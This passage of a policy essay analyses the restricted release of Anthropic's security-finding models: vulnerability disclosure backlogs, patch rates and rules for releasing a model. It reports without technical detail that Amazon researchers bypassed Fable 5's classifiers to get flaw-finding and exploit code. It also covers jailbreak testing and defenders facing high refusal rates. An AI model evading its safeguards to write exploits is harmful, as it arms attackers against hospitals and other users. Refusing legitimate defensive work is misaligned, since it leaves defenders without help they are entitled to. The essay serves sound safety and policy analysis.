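How much Aisle's result shows depends on whether it pointed the models at the flawed code, which Schneier and Lie don't say. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw, and a model catches that flaw but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. If the model is given only the flawed function, it looks perfect. If it is given the whole program, it reports the real flaw along with about 500 false ones. Anthropic also narrowed the search by starting each run at a particular file, but the model had ranked the files itself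 and nobody told it where a flaw was. Testing a model only on code known to be flawed leaves out the rest of the search, as does quoting only the $50 cost of the run that found the OpenBSD flaw.

Even a fair reproduction of the findings would not settle the argument, because Anthropic never claimed that only Mythos could find serious flaws. Carlini and colleagues urged defenders without access to use public models such as Opus 4.6, which had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked. The stronger argument for restricting Mythos Preview is that it could also write the exploits. To rebut this argument, a critic would have to show a public model writing exploits for the same code.

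Schneier and Lie objected to a private company deciding alone whose systems to defend first, an objection that would apply even if every claim about the model were true. They thought Anthropic seemed to be acting responsibly but had limited staff and expertise. When it overlooks software in a hospital or a power grid, the harm falls on people who had no say. They asked for independent audits, mandatory publication of overall performance figures, and funded access for academic and civil-society researchers.

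Anthropic took some steps towards openness. It published a 244-page model card, its first for a model that it wasn't selling, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. It also suggested in April that an independent body of public and private organisations might eventually take over work of this kind. In June, Anthropic still admitted the next 150 organisations itself, after consulting its partners and the US government.

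## Can thousands of flaws be fixed before the model is released?

Anthropic gives partners access to Mythos Preview and also uses it, along with other Claude models, to search open-source software for flaws. It publishes counts of what happens to the flaws it finds. These counts are self-reported and exclude flaws that partners find in their own code, but they are still the best public record of how much repair work maintainers finish while a company withholds a model from release.

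### From a candidate to a patch

Suppose one of the models finds that the image library never checks the picture size. The finding begins as a candidate, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. By 2 November 2026 there were 37,966 candidates.

Anthropic can pass the candidate to one of six outside security firms. The firm reproduces the problem, decides whether it is real and how severe it is, and writes a report for the maintainer. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 6,009 real. A confirmed flaw may then wait again, because Anthropic lacks the capacity to report everything it and the firms have confirmed. Only 1,862 reports had reached maintainers this way.

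Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports to maintainers without an outside check, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for everything. It warns that these may include false alarms. They brought the total to 5,087 reports to 680 projects. Maintainers had replied to 3,635 of them, and Anthropic knew of patches for 629.

The table below compares these counts with the first Anthropic published, on 22 May. The May figures for candidates and reviews come from Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026), and the May review count covers only candidates that Claude rated high or critical.

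| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Reports sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patches known to Anthropic | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Over five months, the share of reports with a patch rose from 6% to 12%, but the number without one tripled.

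Human review is the first limit on how quickly flaws can be fixed. Claude added about 91 candidates a day between the two dates, while reviewers checked about 28. At that pace, they would need about three years to review the 31,590 candidates that no firm had reviewed, even if Claude stopped searching. In *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity estimated in June that the backlog would take 2.4 years to clear, and he expected other people to find many of the same flaws in the meantime.

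In October Anthropic launched a scanner that open-source projects can sign up for. The projects' maintainers check the results themselves, which avoids the queue at the security firms but adds work for maintainers who were already short of time.

Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer tool that many other programs include. In May, he spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings from Mythos and ended up with one low-severity flaw. Anthropic later sent curl a further batch, 34 of which are public. According to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), curl had rejected 19 of these as not being vulnerabilities, about three-quarters of those it had assessed. It had confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

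This is consistent with the firms' finding that 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed were real. They had reviewed only 17% of all candidates, prioritizing those that seemed serious, and their figure includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainer doesn't intend to fix. The figure shouldn't be applied to the unreviewed candidates.

False reports don't explain most of the missing patches either. If 76% of the reports sent without review were false, the same share as at curl, maintainers would still have received about 2,640 real ones, and 629 patches would cover only 24% of them.

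### What counts as patched

Anthropic counts a flaw as patched when a fix comes out after the report, whether or not the maintainer replied. The count leaves out fixes still in progress. Roughly half of the reports had gone out since early September, and a maintainer who received one in late October could hardly have released a tested fix by 2 November. The count can also miss completed fixes, because Anthropic has to notice them and maintainers sometimes make them without publishing an advisory.

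The count is also too generous, because it ignores the patch gap. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (Syed and Khan, 2026) points out that even after the hospital installs an update, a server may keep running the old program until someone restarts it. Meanwhile, attackers can use the patch to work out an exploit. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 recent Firefox patches, the model turned 8 of them into working exploits on its own. From 21 patches for the Windows kernel, whose source code isn't public, it built 8 complete attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

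### What outsiders can check

Anthropic also publishes a ledger with 7,349 entries, one for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows only a date and a hash of Anthropic's description of the flaw, like the hashes it published in April. The severity ratings appear once the maintainer has the report, and the project's name appears only after the disclosure period ends.

The hashed document includes the project, the code version, the flaw's location, the severity ratings and the steps to reproduce it. If Anthropic changed a rating from "medium" to "critical" before publishing the document, the hash would no longer match. Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, so a finding that turns out to be wrong stays in the ledger, marked as withdrawn.

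A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw is real or serious, or that the date beside it is correct. The date comes from Anthropic's records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared. Outsiders who want to check the dates have to keep their own copies of the ledger.

Garrity has followed the ledger since its launch, and his audits have been useful, though VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and his November headline was harsh. He reported that only 15 more flaws had been marked as fixed since September, bringing the total from 202 to 217, while Claude had added almost 12,000 findings. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked this against Anthropic's dashboard and found that the 217 were only part of the 629 patches counted there. The dashboard had listed 421 patches in September, so on Anthropic's broader count maintainers had fixed 208 flaws in those two months. That is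 nearly four a day, up from three a day over the summer, though still far slower than flaws were being reported.

Anthropic labels an entry in the ledger a "duplicate" when it describes the same bug as another of its own entries. VulnCheck also treated the 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first, but Anthropic marks flaws that were already known as withdrawn. In October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports straight to maintainers, but the November figure was 3,225. Adding back the duplicates gives 4,879, so they probably account for the difference. If so, maintainers had to sort through well over a thousand repeated reports.

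Garrity (2026) gives better evidence of rediscovery in a September audit, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, which found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. That is 9% of the 202 flaws then marked as fixed, but less than 1% of the roughly 2,300 that Anthropic had reported. The true share could be anywhere between those figures, because the ledger didn't show the details of most flaws.

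### Five thousand secrets at once

At the old estimate of 5.7% a year, a single flaw has a 98.6% chance of escaping rediscovery for 90 days. Someone who keeps one secret can reasonably ignore the risk, but someone who keeps 5,000 can't. With *N* flaws and a yearly rediscovery rate *p*, the number that somebody else finds within *d* days is on average

*N* × (1 − (1 − *p*)^(*d*/365))

If there are 5,000 flaws and the annual rediscovery rate is 5.7%, other people would find about 24 of them within 30 days and 72 within 90. The first rediscovery would come after about 30 hours on average. Some of the finders would be honest, but the company wouldn't know which flaws the others had found.

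At the older estimates of 15% to 20% a year, the figure for 90 days rises to between about 200 and 270. At 0.5% a day, the made-up rate used earlier for a world with AI, it would be about 1,800. Even at the lowest estimate, dozens of flaws would no longer be secret, and the company would have to keep all 5,000 safe until the repairs were finished.

### A queue that only grows

From 22 May to 2 November, maintainers received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. If a single team handled them all in order of arrival, after *t* days it would have received 21*t* reports and fixed 3*t*, so a report arriving that day would have 18*t* others ahead of it. At three a day, the team would reach it 6*t* days later.

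With a ninety-day deadline, the team fixes in time only the reports from the first 15 days. Everything later is overdue. If the finder allows 180 days, the reports from the first 30 days make it, and if she allows a year, those from the first two months. More generally, when *a* reports arrive and *f* fixes come out each day, the wait for a report that arrives on day *t* is

(*a*/*f* − 1) × *t*

As long as *a* is larger than *f*, this wait eventually exceeds any deadline. The team can catch up only if reports slow down or repairs speed up. If the reports stopped after 90 days, the team would need another 540 days to finish.

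Each of the 680 projects has its own queue. The projects had received an average of seven or eight reports each. Many could clear theirs within weeks, while others might never catch up. A busy project can't rely on maintainers from a quiet one, because a specialist in Wi-Fi drivers may know nothing about image files.

The flaws were there before Claude found them, so the long queue doesn't make the software worse. Every patch removes a flaw that a criminal could have found with the same model after its release. Each extra day of restricted access therefore does some good, but at this pace the known flaws will never all be fixed.

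### Fixing the worst first

If the team always takes serious reports first, rather than working in order of arrival, those reports wait only behind each other and the rest wait longer. How much this helps depends on how many reports count as serious. The table shows a year of the same queue, with 7,665 reports and about 1,100 fixes.

| Share rated serious | Serious reports in the year | Fixed in order of arrival | Fixed when serious ones go first |
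|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 770 | 110 | Nearly all |
| 51.3% | 3,930 | 560 | 1,100 |
| 91.5% | 7,010 | 1,000 | 1,100 |

The team can keep up with serious flaws if fewer than one in seven reports describe one, but ranking reports by severity makes almost no difference if nearly all of them have the top rating.

The last two shares come from real data. Among the findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated by September, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. Both shares are probably higher than they would be for all candidates, because Anthropic reports the worst ones first. Exaggerated ratings do the most harm when a maintainer has too much to read. Garrity complained that the ledger omits the measurements behind each rating, which makes it hard to see why Claude rates flaws so high.

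Attackers use far fewer flaws. By November, VulnCheck had identified 442 flaws with CVE numbers that it could credit to Anthropic, and attackers had exploited two of them. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws in the first half of the year, about the same rate as for flaws in general. Maintainers don't know in advance which one or two flaws in a hundred attackers will choose. If they did, three fixes a day would be plenty. These counts may also miss attacks that went unnoticed. Still, maintainers have good reason to fix a flaw that strangers can reach over the internet before one that needs a very unusual configuration.

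### When the date passes and nothing happens

On 9 June Garrity found that ten flaws in the ledger had passed Anthropic's old 90-day deadline unpublished, and that another 168 would reach it within 30 days. Some of the ten may have had the 14-day extension that the policy allowed. But Anthropic then left the ledger unchanged until shortly before 8 September, so for more than three months outsiders could not see whether it was meeting its deadlines.

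Project Zero, by contrast, has extended so few deadlines that a vendor can be nearly certain it will publish on time. A maintainer who looked at Anthropic's ledger that summer would have concluded that Anthropic's deadlines were not firm. If he had twenty other reports to handle, he would sensibly have started with the ones whose finders publish on time.

Infosecurity Magazine reported in November that Anthropic had allowed 30 extra days for overdue serious flaws. This was better than silently letting the deadline pass, because everyone in the same position got the same terms. It was also humane, since many of the late maintainers were probably overwhelmed. But the extra time went to those who had missed the deadline, and maintainers who have seen one general extension may expect another, even under the stricter deadlines that apply to reports from January 2027.

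The threat to publish also becomes harder to carry out as the backlog grows. Project Zero can argue that a few unfixed flaws make little difference to attackers, but that argument does not hold for thousands. If Anthropic reported 5,000 flaws on one day and maintainers fixed three a day, more than 4,900 unfixed flaws would become public at once when a thirty-day deadline expired. Maintainers can guess that Anthropic would rather not let this happen, which weakens the threat even before the company grants any extension.

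The earlier model of disclosure dates gives slow vendors less time. With three of the 5,000 flaws fixed each day and the same values for harm, its best disclosure date is about day 37 even at the old rediscovery rate, and most of the flaws would still be unfixed by then. But the model assumes users can protect themselves once they know about a flaw, and the hospital can't find a workaround for every program it uses.

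The curl project has already given up some of its embargoes because it receives so many reports. Since 26 October, it has accepted reports of low and medium severity only as public issues. This saves the maintainers from having to keep minor flaws secret, and lets other people see which bugs someone has already reported.

### Where repairs have kept up

Mozilla's work on Firefox shows that a large batch of flaws can be fixed. It fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found in a single release of the browser, about ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found, according to Engadget's *Anthropic says Mythos has already found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities*. By comparison, Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches across 680 projects. Unlike a volunteer working in their spare time, Mozilla has paid engineers who know the code and a release process that delivers fixes automatically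 to most users.

Most of Anthropic's partners are more like Mozilla than like the volunteer, and they have found far more flaws than the dashboard covers. CNA reported in October that partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, while Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code had found 5,500 by October. People had rated more than 33,000 of these as critical or high severity. The data came from only some of the partners, and Anthropic expected the true impact to be at least five times higher.

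The partners' total is larger than the 93,450 CVE records that VulnCheck counted for the year up to 9 November. Many of these flaws are probably in private systems and will never appear in a public catalogue. A company that finds a flaw in its own code can also repair it without arranging an embargo with anyone. If partners had fixed just 5% of what they found, that would be about 6,450 flaws, ten times the 629 on Anthropic's dashboard. The dashboard figure therefore doesn't show that the head start failed.

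Calling it a success because of the 129,000 would be just as wrong. Todd points out that fewer than half of the surveyed partners said how many flaws they had patched. Partners with good results may have been more willing to answer. Without knowing how many flaws were repaired and when the repairs reached customers, we can't tell whether the partners' queues are getting shorter or growing like the one in the example. Bruce Schneier made a similar complaint about the results published in May. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he found it strange that maintainers had patched almost nothing and thought Anthropic's refusal to release details was a big problem.

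AI can also write patches, like the ones Anthropic suggests in its reports. The company's product Claude Security, which scans customers' code with the later model Mythos 5, also proposes a fix for each finding. According to SecurityWeek, a person still has to approve each fix before anyone installs it. This is a sensible precaution, but human review then again limits how quickly flaws can be fixed. To keep up with the reports of 2026, open-source maintainers would have to work nearly seven times as fast as they did. They might manage that if most suggested patches needed only a quick look, and if better models didn't increase the number of reports by as much.

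Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* also announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source projects. TNW (2026) reports that the grants will pay for patches, tools that automate scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack. Such designs could matter most in the long run, because they reduce the number of flaws instead of requiring people to repair them faster. However, the credits pay for the use of Claude, and volunteers may instead need colleagues who can review its work.

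The remaining option is to send fewer reports, as Anthropic's promise to agree a pace with each project implies. Cornelißen runs a small programme that checks every finding and attaches evidence before sending it to a maintainer. By his own count, it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. Careful reports probably helped, but it is also much easier to work with 15 projects, averaging eight flaws each, than with 680 projects.

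In the example, a finder who sent only three reports a day would never overload the team, and could enforce a ninety-day deadline without publishing thousands of flaws. But another 18 findings a day would pile up at Anthropic, and others could still discover those flaws.

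## What release rules could replace a fixed date?

A company that sends maintainers only as many reports as they can fix can't know in advance when enough flaws will be fixed, so any release date it sets is a guess about how fast they will work. It could instead wait until a stated condition is met, release the model in stages to people who verify their identity, or release it to everyone with filters that block dangerous requests. It could also release the model without giving defenders a head start. AI companies tried most of these rules in 2026, and the US government intervened once.

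### Waiting for a date or for a condition

Under a fixed date, the company says when it will open the model and then does so. Nobody has to judge whether the moment is right, which is also why Project Zero's deadlines are credible. The nearest official version is in a US executive order of 2 June 2026. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin from disclose.io, reports that the order includes a voluntary 30-day window before release. The weakness of a fixed date is that the model opens even if the repairs are unfinished.

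A condition ties the release to the purpose of the delay. The company might wait until maintainers have fixed 80% of the serious flaws, or until a rival's model makes further delay pointless. CISA made a similar change in June to its patching rules for US agencies, which used to set fixed deadlines for flaws that attackers were known to be using. As *Policy Pulse* explains, the urgency now depends on how exposed the machine is, whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it does. CISA publishes scores for individual flaws, which makes it harder for an agency to decide that its own flaws can wait.

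Anthropic said it would not release a model as capable as Mythos Preview to the public until its safeguards were strong enough. On 2 June, it wrote that it had "yet to develop" such safeguards. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and described the new safeguards as "robust enough for a general release". Both statements may have been honest, since much testing took place in the weeks before the launch. But the April announcement had set no measurable threshold, so outsiders couldn't tell whether the safeguards had reached the required standard or Anthropic, which earned money from the release, had lowered it.

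A condition about repairs would have been much harder to declare met. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* reports that the partners' 129,000 flaws came from only 33 organisations. By October, just over 9,300 patches had come out for these flaws and those Anthropic had found itself, or about 7%. The true share is probably higher, because many partners didn't say how much they had patched. Still, Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". If it had waited for that reduction, Fable 5 would still have been unreleased four months later.

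If a model is to be released once rivals offer similar ones, someone has to decide which of the rivals' models count. In August, Anthropic described the restriction on Mythos as a "window of time" before similar models became generally available. OpenAI's comparable GPT-5.5 had been available since April, but with filters. If Anthropic had responded by releasing Mythos Preview without filters, it would have given criminals capabilities that OpenAI was trying to withhold from them.

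### Safeguards for everyone

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Project Glasswing's partners Mythos 5, which lacks the cyber safeguards, and released Fable 5, which has them, to everyone. The main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for dangerous requests. When a classifier detects a request about hacking, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5, and Anthropic tells the user. Anthropic set the classifiers to catch many harmless requests too, so that someone who gets slightly past them still can't do much damage. Fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the classifiers, counting requests on other sensitive subjects such as biology.

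If the classifiers work, the public gets the model without its ability to exploit flaws, so that capability isn't released. When nobody tried to evade the classifiers, they stopped Fable 5 from making any progress on Anthropic's cyberattack tasks. One outside partner found that the model refused every harmful request the partner sent in a single message, even with any of 30 publicly known tricks.

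The results were less reassuring against more determined testers. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once. They found none in more than 1,000 hours, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief first test, and criminals will have more time. Anthropic accepts that it probably can't prevent every such jailbreak and aims to make them slow and expensive, so that it can catch attackers before they use one widely. It keeps customers' traffic for 30 days partly for this reason.

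Strict safeguards also hinder defenders. The maintainer of the image library can still use a general model to look for flaws in his own code. But the researcher who found the flaw confirmed it by writing an exploit, which a classifier may well block. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models.

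### A recall after three days

On 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received a US export control directive to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The defenders in Project Glasswing lost access too, though they could presumably go back to Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's other models weren't affected.

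Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had prompted the directive by finding a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

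If those tests are right, the bypass gave attackers nothing new. But Anthropic ran them itself and had a lot to lose from a different result. Press reports of the episode quote no technical evidence from the government that would help settle the question.

The government lifted the restrictions in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again (Geo News, *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models*, 2026). Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at about 100 US organisations. On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Engadget, citing the Financial Times, reports that Lutnick said he did this because Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks proactively.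 Bove (2026) calls the outcome a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99% of the time but also interrupts harmless coding more often. The repair took at most 18 days, within the 30-day deadline that Anthropic later set for serious flaws in other people's software. An ordinary embargo would have kept the bypass secret and left the model running during the repair.

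The power to switch off a hosted model overnight would be valuable if criminals were using a bypass to write new exploits against hospitals. In this case, based on the public evidence, the government used that power to stop something other models were still doing.

### Access by verified identity

A company can also decide what to allow by checking who is asking. OpenAI and Anthropic both divided their defenders into tiers in 2026.

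OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers since August. Members of Daybreak Blue use general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, with safeguards adjusted for authorised defensive work. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for security testing. One of these, GPT-5.6-Cyber, refuses fewer risky requests and can find zero-days and link several exploits, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*.

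OpenAI announced these tiers just after it had slowed work on a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, because of its hacking ability. It released Astra in September as its first model to reach the "critical" level on its own cybersecurity scale. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that OpenAI limited the model to defensive tasks such as code review and planned to give Daybreak members more advanced functions later. Anthropic had done the reverse in April, giving defenders its model's full ability before releasing any version to the public. When Astra launched, its safeguards had to protect software that most defenders had not yet been able to test with the model's full ability.

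Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into a three-tier Cyber Verification Program in October. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says that the company's general models now "block most cyber work" and that approved members face fewer blocks. The table summarises the current rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
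|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Studying malicious software, confirming flaws, responding to attacks | Authorised attacks to test an organisation's security | The same for critical systems, such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though reviews are taking longer | None |
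| US government takes part in the review | Not stated | Not stated | Yes |

This is an improvement for the volunteer who maintains the image library. In April he needed a place in a separate open-source programme. Now he can apply for Defense Access himself with a paid account and official ID such as a passport, and he should hear back within days.

Anthropic also tested what each level of access permits. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the company ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of ten simulated multi-stage cyber operations. With no special access, the safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. With Defense Access, they intervened in 46, and the other four succeeded. With Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34.

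The jump from none to 34 shows that the safeguards, not the model's limits, were preventing the attacks. But a request that plainly describes an attack is the easiest kind to block, and a careful criminal would disguise the attack. The four successes matter too, because Defense Access has the lightest checks. A criminal could apply with a false identity or, more simply, steal a member's account. Anthropic tries to limit this by monitoring how members use the models and requiring them to secure their accounts.

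Tiers can also exclude people who need help. Under the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company considers the laws where an applicant operates and the risk that the applicant could be forced to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These precautions are sensible, but a hospital supplier in a country with intrusive laws has the same security flaws as one elsewhere, and the patients who depend on it had no say in those laws.

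### No head start

A company can also give the full ability to everyone on the same day. The release of Kimi K3, the strongest open model tested in 2026, came close to this because its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. Under this rule, maintainers don't need anyone's approval to get access, and nobody has to decide which hospitals matter most. The rule does little harm if the new model is hardly better at attacks than existing models. If it is much better, criminals can start work on attacks before any maintainer has finished a patch.

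### Five rules and three rivals

A small calculation compares the rules for the case where somebody else is about to release a similar model. It counts the serious flaws still unfixed on the day of the capability release, meaning the first day criminals can freely use a model of this kind, whoever supplies it.

Suppose there are 1,000 serious flaws that the model can find, and maintainers fix three a day under every rule. The other assumptions are also made up:

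- The fixed date is day 90, and the company then releases the model without filters.
- The conditional rule releases it without filters once maintainers have fixed 80% of the flaws, or once any comparable model appears.
- Under the tiered rule, the company never opens the full ability to the public, and no member misuses it.
- Filters on a public model hold for 120 days, after which criminals get past them for good.
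- A rival that runs its model on its own servers adds filters of the same quality, whereas an open model has no effective filters from the start.

Criminals can therefore use a rival's model freely from day 134 if the rival is two weeks behind, and from day 300 if it is six months behind. If an open-weight model is six months behind, they can use it freely from day 180. Some release rules make these dates earlier.

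| Rule | Rival 2 weeks behind | Rival 6 months behind | Open weights 6 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed date | 730 | 730 | 730 |
| Stated conditions | 958 | 460 | 460 |
| Tiers by identity | **598** | **100** | **460** |
| Safeguards for everyone | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| No head start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Tiers leave the fewest flaws open with either rival, and tie with the conditional rule when the threat is an open model. This is partly due to the example's setup, since a company that never releases the full ability can't be the first to do so. The people who got into Mythos Preview in April showed that real members could also misuse their access. A restriction with no end delays useful work indefinitely, like the endlessly extended embargoes that CERT/CC warns against.

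The conditional rule does badly against the nearest rival because its condition is too broad, so a filtered model triggers the release of an unfiltered one on day 14. If the condition counted only models that criminals can use freely, the rule would leave 598, 200 and 460 flaws open in the three cases, matching the tiered rule in two of them. Unlike the tiered rule, it would also let the company release the model once the repairs are done.

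The result for public safeguards depends heavily on the figure of 120 days for how long filters last. If Anthropic can repair each bypass as quickly as it repaired Amazon's, its filters could last much longer. If its filters never failed, this rule would do as well as tiers against open weights. Against the rivals, there would be no capability release as long as their filters held too.

Wider access could also speed up repairs, since more maintainers could use the model. If filters last 120 days, this rule would beat tiers against open weights only if maintainers fixed more than 4.5 flaws a day instead of three. Against a rival six months behind, they would have to fix more than 7.5 a day. That is a lot to expect from maintainers who already have more reports than they can handle.

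Anthropic and OpenAI now combine tiers with a filtered public model. In the example, this combination leaves 640 flaws open in every case, because criminals can wait for the public filters to fail. The companies accept this risk so that everyone else can use the model for work unrelated to hacking. The example leaves out that benefit, which is probably very large. It also leaves out the patch gap, so the hospital may still have some of the "fixed" flaws on release day.

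### Who should decide?

The developer knows the most about its model and can act fastest, but it loses sales while it delays release. In June, Anthropic judged for itself whether its safeguards met its own condition, and outsiders could not easily check its judgment. Bruce Schneier and David Lie objected to leaving such choices to a private company, and Anthropic's two statements, a week apart, illustrate the problem.

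A government doesn't have the same commercial interest and can stop a release that a company wants. The June order shows the danger of using that power without settled rules. *Policy Pulse* pointed out that the order had no published technical threshold and no visible way to appeal. The government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the Pentagon at the time, and without a stated standard, outsiders can't tell whether the dispute influenced the order.

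Other companies can't tell what would trigger the next order either. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI replied that such a process should not "become the long-term default" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

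A national government also looks after its own country first. US organisations got Mythos 5 back before Glasswing's foreign partners did, although both groups depend on much of the same software. The US government now helps vet new applicants for Anthropic's Specialized Access, who may include foreign power companies and banks. Existing Glasswing members don't need new approval for the models they already use. The government's help is useful because it may know things about an applicant that Anthropic can't find out. But a foreign bank could be refused access over a dispute between governments that has nothing to do with the bank's security.

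A neutral coordinator would have less of either bias. In software disclosure, CERT/CC can bring the parties together and publish a flaw, but it can't make a vendor write a patch. Similarly, a coordinator for model releases could stop a company that ignored its findings only if a government backed it. It would also need access to the unreleased model and staff who can test it. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, already have such staff. Both belong to governments, so neither is fully neutral, but they don't sell models.

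Dividing the decision would be better than giving all of it to one of the three. The conditions for release should be public before anyone knows which model they will delay. A body that earns nothing from the release should test whether the model meets them. A government should be able to block the release, but it should have to publish its reasons and allow an appeal. Anthropic supports giving the government that power through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law. After the recall, Anthropic promised designated government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so more of the argument should at least happen before launch.

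Anthropic is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would score how far a jailbreak goes beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Based on Anthropic's tests, Amazon's bypass would score low on the first measure. With an agreed scale, the government would have had to explain why a low score justified a recall, or show that the score was wrong. But the companies drafting the scale will have their own products scored on it, so someone else should have the final say on what counts as severe.
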